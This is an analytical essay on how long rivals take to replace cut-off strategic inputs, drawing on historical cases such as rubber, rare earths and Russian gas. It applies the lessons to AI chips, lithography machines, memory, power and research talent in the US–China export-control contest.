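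In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride (used to etch and clean chips), photoresists for EUV, and fluorinated polyimide (a film for flexible displays). The South Korean government planned to secure the most urgent materials within a year, under a programme to spend about $6 billion over seven years on materials, parts and equipment. By January 2020 a Korean company, Soulbrain, was ready to mass-produce very pure liquid hydrogen fluoride, and hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan fell by more than 80 percent between 2018 and 2020.

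Photoresists were harder to replace. Korean chipmakers bought some from a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium, and a Korean version passed Samsung's tests at the end of 2021, but Japan was still the main supplier when it lifted the controls in 2023. The polyimide rule did little damage because Korean firms had already begun making the film. Japan granted licences throughout, so nobody knows how Korea would have coped with a complete ban.

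Europe had a larger volume to replace. Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the European Commission said that the EU could reduce its demand for Russian gas by two-thirds within the year. Imports fell by about half in 2022 and were down by more than two-thirds in 2023, which fits Camba's statement that Europe replaced most Russian energy imports in under two years. The EU bought liquefied gas from the United States and others, bought more pipeline gas from Norway, and cut its gas use by almost a fifth. Germany, which had no terminal for liquefied gas before the war, opened a floating one in December 2022. Gas briefly cost more than ten times its usual price, and governments set aside over €500 billion to protect consumers from high energy bills.

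### Soviet computers and Chinese jet engines

The Soviet Union tried for decades to catch up in computing while a Western alliance restricted what it could buy. In the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360, which had gone on sale in 1964. The first Soviet-bloc copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet factories also copied Intel's processors, producing an equivalent of the 8080 (1974) by the end of the 1970s and of the 8086 (1978) in the mid-1980s. The copies worked, but factories struggled to make them in large numbers and to a consistent quality, and the Soviet Union never caught up.

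China set up a company to develop commercial jet engines in 2009. Its first large project was the CJ-1000A, an engine for China's C919 airliner, and early plans called for it to enter service by about 2020. The C919 began carrying passengers in 2023 with engines from CFM, a joint venture of GE and the French firm Safran. When the United States suspended some engine exports for several weeks in 2025, China still had no certified engine of its own for the plane.

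A modern engine needs turbine blades that survive gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and regulators and airlines want proof that it will run safely for thousands of hours. China had little reason to rush while it could buy a better engine. This case shows how long development takes when imports continue. A cut-off might have brought more money and made customers more willing to buy the Chinese engine.

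### How good the forecasts were

| Input and cut-off | Forecast or plan at the time | Actual time | Full or partial | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American rubber, 1942 | 18 months to build plants for 100,000 tons a year | 18 months for that volume, 2 to 2.5 years for most of the need | Partial | Stockpiling before the war |
| Soviet atomic bomb, from 1945 | From two years to never; CIA in 1948: mid-1953 | 4 years | Full for a first bomb | Copying a proven plutonium design |
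| Japanese light rare earths, 2010 | No dated forecast | 2 years to first large shipments | Partial | Investing in an existing miner |
| Japanese heavy rare earths, 2010 | No dated forecast; "solved" in 2023 | 15 years to first shipments from Lynas | Partial | Using less in each magnet |
| Korean hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | Secure supply in a year | 6 to 12 months | Nearly full | Purifying it at home |
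| Korean photoresists, 2019 | Secure supply in a year | More than 3 years | Partial | Buying from Japanese-owned plants abroad |
| Russian gas in Europe, 2022 | Two-thirds by the end of 2022 | Under 2 years for two-thirds | Partial | Using less |
| Soviet computers, from the late 1960s | No dated forecast | About 8 years behind the first model copied | Partial, never caught up | Copying IBM |
| Chinese jet engines, from 2009 | In service by about 2020 | More than 16 years | None by 2025 | Importing |

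Forecasters were often too optimistic about their own side. Jones's agency overestimated its stockpile, American officials overestimated Latin American rubber, and Brussels and the Chinese engine makers missed their dates. Most American estimates of how long a rival would need to build the bomb were too long. Chinese targets for EUV may therefore be too early and Western forecasts too late, although the bomb is only one case and so is thin evidence about Western forecasts.

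Seven cases are also too few for a reliable base rate, and they are all famous. Historians write more about dramatic successes and costly failures than about shortages that a purchasing department solved in three months or projects that a ministry quietly abandoned. The forecasts have a similar bias, since people still quote Groves largely because he was so wrong. Governments announce targets partly to motivate people, so a missed target does not always mean that anyone misjudged the work. The start dates are debatable too, because only the rubber case began with a sudden and nearly complete loss of supply.

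### What separated the fast cases from the slow ones

Comparisons within a country are the most useful, because the government and wealth stay roughly the same. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb in four years but never caught up in computing. The bomb was a fixed target, and a handful of working bombs would change the balance of power. In computing, the standard kept rising, and the country needed many thousands of reliable machines.

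In the American rubber programme, output depended heavily on the choice of process. Planners relied mainly on making butadiene from petroleum, which nobody had done on a large scale. Chemists also knew how to make it from alcohol, and in 1942 the government added large plants that used this process. By June 1944 those plants had produced about three-quarters of all the butadiene, with less than half of the planned capacity.

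A similar reason probably explains why South Korea replaced hydrogen fluoride faster than photoresists. Hydrogen fluoride is a simple compound, and the task was to make it purer. A photoresist is a mixture made to a secret recipe, and a chipmaker has to test each new one on its own production line.

Japan's experience shows the value of another seller, since Lynas already had a mine when Japan was seeking one. But over 99 percent of heavy rare earths still go through Chinese refineries, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions*. The long supply chain adds to this dependence, because a country with its own ore still needs people who can refine it, make alloys and powders, and press and heat them into magnets. Sanderson (2026), in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, finds that much of this expertise has disappeared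 outside China.

Willingness to pay matters too, and it depends on how much damage the shortage does. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, calculate that losing 5 percent of the world's integrated circuits would cost about $25 billion a year once the economy had adjusted. In the short run it would cost $250 billion, because factories could not finish goods that need the missing chips. Governments can therefore justify very expensive replacements while the shortage lasts.

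Money for new refineries is harder to raise once supplies return. Tagami, of the Institute of Geoeconomics in Tokyo, notes that existing suppliers could increase output and push prices down until a new refinery fails. He suggests that governments guarantee to buy everything such a refinery makes. Japan's slow progress on heavy rare earths after the 2010 embargo ended fits this explanation. Investment in alternatives did not prevent a severe shortage in Japan 16 years after the embargo, although Camba argues that such investment makes pressure over rare earths less effective.

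### Which cases the AI inputs resemble

EUV lithography most resembles jet engines and Soviet chips, because it depends on unpublished know-how and a long chain of suppliers, and the standard keeps rising. The main difference is that Beijing seems willing to spend almost as freely as Stalin did on the bomb. The bomb also supports the method behind the forecast of 2037 to 2044, which assumes that China will move at ASML's pace. But an EUV machine has to run all year, unlike a bomb, which only has to work once. The range should therefore stay the same, with more weight on dates after 2044 and on the possibility that China never has a commercial machine.

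The Soviet team's delay also provides a rough check on Beijing's target of working chips from the EUV prototype by 2028, three years after engineers completed the prototype. The Soviet project took 60 percent longer than planned. The same overrun would move Beijing's date to about 2030, which is when people close to the Chinese project expect working chips.

The past cut-offs give no strong reason to change the estimate for immersion DUV. Plans for high-bandwidth memory deserve more doubt. Chinese firms already make it but now have to make far more, as American synthetic rubber companies did in 1943. The first official forecast for that year was more than twice the actual output of the main type of synthetic rubber. If CXMT falls short by a similar proportion, Huawei will not be able to match its 2026 output using Chinese memory in 2028, so 2029 or later is a safer estimate. Matching Nvidia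 is more like the Soviet attempt to catch up with IBM, because the standard rises every year.

Electric power is like Russian gas in that the technology is familiar, several companies sell it, and buyers can use less at peak times. The speed at which Germany built its gas terminal suggests that the three-year emergency estimate for a one-gigawatt site is realistic if a government waives its usual procedures. The ordinary estimate should stay at three to seven years, because nobody has declared that kind of emergency for data centres. An emergency programme would also meet resistance. When the rubber plants got priority for valves, pumps and boilers, the official in charge of petroleum bitterly resented it.

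None of the seven cases isolates the loss of skilled people, so the estimates for researchers have to rest on the evidence from laboratories. Where a rival can collect or buy equivalent training data, the closest case is hydrogen fluoride, and months is still a fair estimate. Data whose value lies in how a company selects and tests it is closer to photoresist, and months is probably too short.

The physics of the atomic bomb is a close parallel to algorithms. The Soviets knew a bomb could work, so they didn't have to ask whether to try, and spies supplied many of the details. They spent most of the four years they needed building reactors and finding uranium. The estimate of months can therefore stand for a method that rivals know works, provided they already have the chips to use it.

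## Judging how a cut-off changes the time to replace

A cut-off makes substitutes more valuable, so governments spend more on them and customers accept worse products. Japan invested in an Australian mining company only after China had stopped selling rare earths to Japan, and the United States began building butadiene plants only after Japan had entered the war. An estimate of the time to replace an input will usually be too long if it assumes that the rival will keep working at its pace from before the cut-off.

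A simple way to include the response is to ask how much of the remaining work the rival could speed up:

$T = w\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{k}\right)$

Here $w$ is the number of years of work left at the old pace, $f$ is the share of that work that extra money, people and customers could speed up, and $k$ is how many times faster that share would go. Suppose a machine would take 15 more years at the old pace, and a cut-off would make 60 percent of the work go three times as fast. The rival would then need nine years, six for the work that cannot be sped up and three for the rest.

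The controller could also keep selling for a while and impose the ban later.

| When sales end | Work left at the old pace | Replacement time | Rival is independent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 15 years | 9 years | 9 years |
| In 5 years | 10 years | 6 years | 11 years |
| In 10 years | 5 years | 3 years | 13 years |
| Never | None by year 15 | No cut-off | 15 years |

An immediate ban causes the longest shortage, but it makes the rival independent six years sooner than if sales had continued. How bad that trade-off is depends mostly on $k$. If the rival is already working as fast as it can, $k$ is 1, and an immediate ban leaves it short for 15 years without making it independent any sooner.

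A rival can respond to the threat of a ban before the ban begins. If the rival in the first row had two years' warning and sped up its work immediately, it would need only seven more years once the ban began.

This adjustment applies only to inputs the rival can still buy. China lost access to EUV in 2019, and the forecast of 2037 to 2044 already starts from a prototype China built afterwards, so adjusting that forecast would count China's response to the cut-off twice. But China still imports immersion DUV machines, and a complete ban might bring forward the forecast of 2032 to 2038.

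### Why the last few percent of a market matter

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model how much a country can demand by threatening to withhold an input. The buyer gives in as long as complying would hurt it less than losing the input. The country's power is therefore the difference between what the buyer earns with the input and what it would earn with the best alternative.

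The size of the gap depends on the controller's share of supply and on how easily the buyer can switch. Economists measure ease of switching by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. With an elasticity of 2, a supplier that raises its price by 1 percent relative to its competitors sells about 2 percent less relative to them. If the controller withholds a share $\omega$ of the buyer's foreign supply, the effective cost of that supply is multiplied by

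$M = \left(\frac{1}{1-\omega}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$

| Share withheld | Cost multiplied by, if $\sigma$ = 2 | Cost multiplied by, if $\sigma$ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.38 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.58 |
| 95% | 20 | 1.82 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.51 |

A controller loses more power when its share falls from 99 to 90 percent than when it falls from 90 to 50. This fits Fishman's observation that working chokepoints usually involve a share close to 90 percent. A rival can therefore remove much of the controller's leverage without replacing the whole supply. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain a lot of security by slightly diversifying a few critical inputs.

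The last column shows that market share alone is a poor guide to how much a supplier can raise the cost of an input. When buyers can switch easily, even a supplier with 99 percent of the market can make the input only about two and a half times as expensive. Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 6 for goods in general and 1.78 for financial services. Lithography machines are presumably much harder to substitute than the average good.

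The formula assumes that the buyer can get as much as it wants from the remaining suppliers at the same price. This is a poor assumption for AI chips, because Huawei lacks the memory and wafers to take over Nvidia's Chinese customers. The model also leaves out the time needed to build new factories, so it measures a controller's power at one moment but not how quickly that power fades.

### Why buyers diversify and sellers promise restraint

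In the model, governments set their policies before the controller makes its demands. They foresee that once their companies depend on the controller, it will demand almost everything they gain from the relationship. The buyer would then be no better off than with its own substitute, so it can gain only by improving that substitute. Buying from the controller makes the substitute harder to improve, because the home producer loses customers and the lower costs that come with size.

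In the simplest version of the model, every country stops using the controller's product and subsidizes its own. Clayton and colleagues call this outcome extreme, and in their general model countries only move toward it. When the product is a shared system, such as a payment network, each country that leaves makes it less useful to the others, which gives them a reason to leave too.

A controller can sometimes do better by limiting its demands. Suppose access to foreign chips is worth $100 billion a year to a country, and its own chips are worth $60 billion. The controller can then demand concessions worth up to $40 billion, which would leave the country with $60 billion. But if banning foreign chips would give the country's producers enough experience to make their chips worth $70 billion, the country does better by imposing the ban, and the controller gets nothing. If the controller had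 promised never to take more than $20 billion, the country would have kept at least $80 billion by continuing to buy, and both sides would have been better off.

A promise of continued supply works only if the buyer believes it, and recent American policy gives the buyer little reason to. In April 2025, the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*). By August the administration had reversed the decision, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. A Chinese company would reasonably conclude that its supply depends on the state of trade negotiations.

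Restraint also does not help a controller that wants to deny the rival the input entirely. Many American chip controls have that stated purpose, so the case for selling chips has to rest on something else.

### The dispute over selling chips to China

Jensen Huang, who has an obvious commercial interest as Nvidia's chief executive, argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while a ban helps to build a competitor. Camba similarly argues for selling chips that are slower than the best American ones but better than Chinese ones, because they tie customers to American hardware and software and discourage China from developing its own. Opponents reply that China pursues self-sufficiency either way, so sales only add to its compute. In the formula above, Huang's argument implies a large $k$, and his opponents' argument implies a $k$ close to 1.

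*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a related choice for two powers that trade with each other while competing for influence over other countries. The United States profits from selling chips to China, but Chinese companies use them to make AI products that other countries could buy instead of American ones. That weakens any American threat to cut those countries off. Withholding chips is therefore more attractive when the two powers' AI products are close substitutes than when they serve different purposes.

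Chinese open-weight models are only a few months behind the best American models, which suggests that they are fairly close substitutes and favours withholding chips. But this economic model gives each country a fixed stock of chips, so it leaves out Huang's worry that China would respond to a ban by learning to make more.

AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The main Nvidia chip offered was the H200, which has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. If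 all 879,000 had been H200s, they would have provided about as much computing capacity as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

In July the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing was also limiting purchases. That month it told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The first deliveries came in August under case-by-case import licences, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

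By November Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China, although it had American approval to sell them. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number Washington had approved.

This episode weakens Huang's argument, because sales cannot keep China dependent if Beijing refuses to let companies buy. Clayton and colleagues would expect a government that feared coercion to behave this way. But the sales were also too small to add much to China's compute, so the opponents' main worry did not materialize, though it might have if Beijing had let companies buy everything they wanted.

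### How much the controls have sped China up

China's main chip programmes are older than the controls. The government has backed SMEE's lithography work since 2002, set up the Big Fund in 2014 and announced "Made in China 2025" in 2015. The fund's first phase raised about 139 billion yuan before the Dutch government blocked EUV exports to China in 2019. Its second raised 204 billion in 2019, before Washington extended its controls to China's whole chip industry in 2022, and its third raised 344 billion in 2024. This supports the view that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway.

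But the programmes had produced little in lithography as long as chipmakers could import better machines. The recruitment drive for foreign experts began in 2019, and serious commercial work on EUV began in 2021. Lind and Mastanduno report that Huawei has invested in a large research centre for chipmaking equipment and hired former employees of ASML and other leading toolmakers. By 2026 a Chinese company was making immersion machines.

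Customers changed more slowly. Chinese chipmakers were still avoiding domestic lithography machines in 2023, although they have begun to buy more domestic tools of other kinds. Money alone had not given toolmakers the factory experience they needed, but the controls gave chipmakers a reason to provide it. For chipmaking tools, $k$ therefore looks clearly larger than 1. It is hard to say how much larger, because Chinese engineering was improving anyway and nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

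Cutting off finished AI chips, by contrast, probably does little to speed Huawei up while memory and wafers limit its output. Huawei already sells all it can make, so in 2026 an imported H200 takes few sales from it and immediately gives a Chinese laboratory more compute. This could change around the end of the decade if Chinese memory becomes plentiful and Huawei has to compete for customers. The best reason to sell Nvidia's chips before then is that engineers who work with them have less reason to learn Huawei's software.

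The evidence therefore supports Huang's argument more strongly for tools, which Nvidia does not sell, than for chips. But selling tools has a downside too, since every immersion machine SMIC imports lets it make more AI chips.

### Whether chip controls outlast rare-earth controls

In January 2026 Camba predicted that American control of semiconductors would last, while China's control of rare earths would fade. Camba compared the two on durability, replaceability, precision, feedback and sustainability.

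Camba argues that a rare-earth ban has most of its effect at the start. Prices jump, governments intervene, and new mines and refineries become worth building. Projects in Canada, Australia, Norway and elsewhere could greatly reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s if they open as planned. EUV will probably take longer to replace, so Camba is probably right about the most advanced machines. Immersion DUV is a much closer comparison, because China may replace it in the early or mid-2030s. Japan's shortage in 2026 also shows that control over heavy rare earths can last more than 15 years if investors lose interest between crises.

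The evidence on replaceability supports Camba's view more clearly. Western companies developed the main methods for separating rare earths decades ago, and the United States, Australia and Brazil have large reserves. The United States and its allies control about 90 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, and much of the knowledge behind it is unpublished. Camba accepts that heavy rare earths are a partial exception because separating them is difficult and the market is small.

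A precise cut-off hurts its target without hurting the country that imposes it. American rules can specify how fast a chip may be, whereas Camba expects a rare-earth export ban to raise prices inside China as traders hoard material. The evidence is that one Chinese benchmark price rose about 40 percent in August 2025, after a disruption to shipments. One month's prices are weak support, because an export ban would normally leave more material in China and lower prices there. China has also targeted particular customers quite precisely. It nearly stopped selling dysprosium and terbium to Japan, and it warned South Korean companies not to send American military contractors equipment that contains Chinese rare earths, according to Lind and Mastanduno.

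Camba's argument about feedback is the least convincing. Camba says that each rare-earth ban leads buyers to fund alternatives, while Chinese purchases of American chips fund the next generation of those chips. But the second effect requires sales, and Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. When the United States withholds chips or tools, China responds much as the West does to rare-earth bans, with more state money for alternatives and customers more willing to buy them. Camba counts this feedback against China but largely ignores it when assessing the United States.

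Sustainability is how hard it is for the controller to keep a cut-off in place. Pollution and rising wages have made Chinese refining more expensive. The United States has deep capital markets and profitable technology companies, but Camba concedes that US controls also depend on allies. China may have the advantage here, because it can withhold most of its refined rare earths without another government's permission.

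Camba's forecast holds for EUV but is doubtful for semiconductors as a whole. Even a short-lived control can be useful. The United States extended its export rules to foreign affiliates in September 2025. China announced new rare-earth licensing within ten days, and both sides then agreed to suspend their measures for a year. China got the US suspension long before any new Western mine could open.

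### Keeping the suppliers together

The United States cannot on its own withhold most of the key inputs. ASML is Dutch, Japanese companies make photoresist and many other chipmaking tools and materials, South Korean companies make most high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC is Taiwanese. Their governments have more to lose than Washington does from cutting off China, which is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Netherlands also faces no direct military threat from China. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed to limit exports only "under significant duress".

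The closest precedent is CoCom, an informal group through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales of military and dual-use technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its members did at most 10 percent of their trade with the bloc and met regularly to agree on lists of banned goods. They still quarrelled, governments asked for thousands of exceptions a year in the 1970s, and some companies broke the rules. Toshiba Machine refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines until it learned that French companies were selling similar ones. The Soviets used Toshiba's machines to make quieter submarine propellers.

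The United States made matters worse when it tried to force allies to comply. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, it imposed sanctions that also applied to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told those companies to fulfil their contracts anyway.

Lind and Mastanduno expect today's controls to weaken as CoCom's did, only faster, because China is a larger customer and better at using the technology it obtains. The Defense Department estimated that the American lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. But CoCom outlasted the Soviet Union, and a coalition's controls can leak badly and still keep a rival behind, especially one that needs large volumes. Huawei's 2023 phone and DeepSeek's R1, which Lind and Mastanduno cite as signs that the current controls are failing, don't show that China can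 make enough AI chips. Huawei's output is still only about 4% of Nvidia's.

A bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, could soon test the coalition. It would give the American government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable controls on chipmaking equipment. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The bill covers immersion DUV machines and support for machines already in China (EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026)). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

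The ban on support could matter more than the ban on sales, because China would rely on its existing DUV machines, which would probably wear out faster without ASML's engineers and spare parts. But 150 days' warning would let Chinese chipmakers stock up, as they did when earlier American rules took effect before allied ones. At its average rate from 2021 to 2024, China would import about 18 DUV machines in that time, and it would presumably try to buy more.

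The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill, which supporters have attached to the annual defence bill. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" in early December 2026, and that the EU's trade commissioner had also raised serious concerns. People's Daily Online is Chinese state media and has an interest in publicizing the dispute, but the Dutch objections are public and consistent.

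Allies can respond to American pressure much as China does, by replacing the American parts that give Washington authority over their products. Satellite makers did this after the United States tightened its export rules. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005.

A forecaster therefore has to estimate how long the coalition will last as well as how long the rival will need. If a key supplier has a chance $p$ of leaving in any year, the expected number of full years of control before the rival catches up is

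$E = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-p)^t$

Suppose a rival would need nine years to replace what a narrow ban cuts off, and that allies support the ban, so the chance that a key supplier leaves is 5 percent each year. A wider ban that Washington forces on allies gives the rival more to replace, which raises the replacement time to 11 years, but it also raises the yearly chance that a key supplier leaves to 10 percent. The narrow ban would last seven years on average and the wider one just over six.

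## Working out how long control gives political advantage

Seven years of control over an input may be far more than a government needs or far too little, depending on whether it wants to bargain for concessions, slow a rival's AI, or gain a lead in AI that outlasts the control.

### What the control is for

Bargaining can work with a short window, but a short window limits what the controller can ask for. A shortage hurts only until the replacement is ready, whereas a lasting concession costs the rival something every year. If the shortage costs $c$ a year and lasts $W$ years, and $r$ is the yearly interest rate, the largest lasting concession worth making costs

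$k = c\,(1 - e^{-rW})$

a year. Suppose the shortage costs $100 billion a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. To avoid a two-year shortage, the rival should accept a lasting cost of at most $9.5 billion a year. To avoid a ten-year shortage, it should accept up to $39 billion. It could still make a single payment of up to $190 billion to avoid the two-year shortage.

Short windows of control therefore suit demands that are temporary or that the rival can meet once. China's rare-earth licensing in 2025 got the United States to suspend a rule for a year but did not get it repealed. Impatient leaders will concede more. A president who fears losing office next year may care little about costs after that. At an interest rate of 50 percent, avoiding the two-year shortage would justify accepting a lasting cost of $63 billion a year.

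Slowing a rival's AI takes longer. At the growth rates used earlier, the leaders' effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. A rival that got no new chips might still get the threefold gain from better algorithms. Each year it would make about five months' worth of the leaders' progress, so it would fall seven months further behind in a year and a full year further behind in about 20 months. China would fall behind more slowly because Huawei keeps making chips, but a rival could fall behind faster if the chip shortage also slowed its experiments.

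CSIS also argues that a restriction works only if the controller detects a workaround before the rival has turned the input into military capability. Detection can be slow. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but the analysis was published in September 2026, by which time laboratories could already have used those chips to train several models.

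A controller gains a lasting lead only if its rivals are short of the input at the right time. The decisive advance might be an AI that can take over AI research from people, which could let its owner pull further ahead. A rival that replaced the input two years earlier would have time to recover much of the lost ground, but even a brief shortage could matter a great deal if it coincided with the advance.

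### Why a cut-off takes time to bite

A rival keeps its existing chips when sales stop. If the compute it needs triples each year, a stock that meets its whole need today covers a third of that need after one year and a ninth after two. If the need grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the same stock covers $1/g^t$ of the need after $t$ years.

Tripling is an invented rate, but it is close to the measured ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year Epoch AI measured, faster than raw computing power.

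| What the rival wants to keep up with | Growth per year | Need covered after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 3 times | 33% | 11% |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5 times | 20% | 4% |
| The world's total AI computing capacity | 3.3 times | 30% | 9% |
| The world's capacity for running AI agents | 4.6 times | 22% | 5% |

The fivefold rate applies to a rival that uses all its chips to train one model as large as the leaders'. For a rival that wants to keep its share of the world's computing power, the rate is 3.3-fold a year. The 3.3-fold rate will probably fall, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter now grows only 2.5-fold a year, and total capacity can't outgrow sales indefinitely. At 2.5-fold growth, the stock would still cover 40 percent of the need after one year and 16 percent after two.

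Cutting off an input takes longer to have an effect the further back the input is in the supply chain. Access to rented chips can end in a day, but TSMC took between one and two years to get from its first tools to volume production in Taiwan and Arizona. A ban on sales of new immersion DUV machines in January 2027 would therefore have little effect on Chinese chip output before 2028, and the effect on AI models would come later still. A ban on servicing the machines China already has could reduce output sooner.

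### How soon a decisive advance might come

A year of control is worth more when AI is improving quickly. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. On METR's original chart, this length doubled every four months, an eightfold increase each year (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If the original trend continued, models could do tasks eight times as long as today's in November 2027, and 64 times as long in November 2028.

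The trend is more reliable than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Errors in the human completion times could make the task lengths too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But with task lengths doubling every four months, an error that large shifts the date when models reach a given length by only about five months.

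More importantly, success on these tasks may not carry over to research. Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported.

METR has also assessed AI R&D inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

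The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts largely because of this assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at almost all tasks before 2028. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

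These forecasts can change quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had barely moved. Kokotajlo, who expected the AI researcher soonest, then gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Three months later the whole group expected it in 2027. No estimate for chips or power in the earlier sections has moved that far so quickly, so the date of the advance may be the least certain part of the calculation.

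In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasts like these are far too aggressive because they rely on tidy test tasks. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work to compare the lengths of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Extrapolating from test scores gives 26.7 hours for September 2026. In real work, the models could handle tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google at that success rate, so the extrapolated figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

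Even a 133-fold error might not delay the advance by much, because it amounts to about seven doublings, or about two years and four months at METR's pace. But Naam also finds that task lengths in OpenAI's work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If they doubled only once a year, task lengths in real work would not reach the level extrapolated for 2026 until late 2033, and a decisive advance would come later. Four months is a short period for inferring a trend, and Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Still, the argument is a good reason to plan for the 2030s as well as 2028.

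### Which shortages would last long enough

The table below uses an early, a middle and a late date for the advance. It assumes that a cut-off begins on 1 January 2027, that the controller can enforce it, and that allies keep to it. The bans on EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory began earlier, so those rows use the dates already estimated for them.

| Input withheld | Replacement ready | Short in mid-2028? | Short in mid-2032? | Short in mid-2040? |
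|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 2037 to 2044, or later | Yes | Yes | About even odds |
| Immersion DUV machines for 7 nm | 2032 to 2038 | Barely, because existing machines still run | Probably | No |
| AI chips in Nvidia's volume, bought or rented | After 2030 | Yes | Probably | Only if EUV is still missing |
| High-bandwidth memory for Huawei's 2026 output | 2029 or later | Yes | Probably not | No |
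| A gigawatt of power for an American company | 2030 to 2034 | Yes | Only on the slowest routes | No |
| A frontier research team | 2028 to 2030, or up to 2032 without experienced recruits | Probably | No | No |
| A secret training method | Late 2027 to early 2029 | Only if rivals have to rediscover it | No | No |
| Data that rivals can buy or collect | 2027 | No | No | No |

If the advance comes in 2028, almost every input matters. A secret that lasts 18 months or a team that takes two years to rebuild could decide who reaches it first. By 2032 most of these advantages have gone, leaving chips, the machines that make them and perhaps the slowest grid connections. By 2040 only EUV machines might still be out of reach, and the shortage of the best chips would depend on them.

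An early date also favours controls that take effect immediately. A new ban on immersion DUV machines would do little by mid-2028, although it could matter a lot in 2032. Ending cloud rentals would reduce a rival's compute at once. A government that expects the advance in 2028 should worry more about rented chips than about new DUV machines, even though the machines take much longer to replace.

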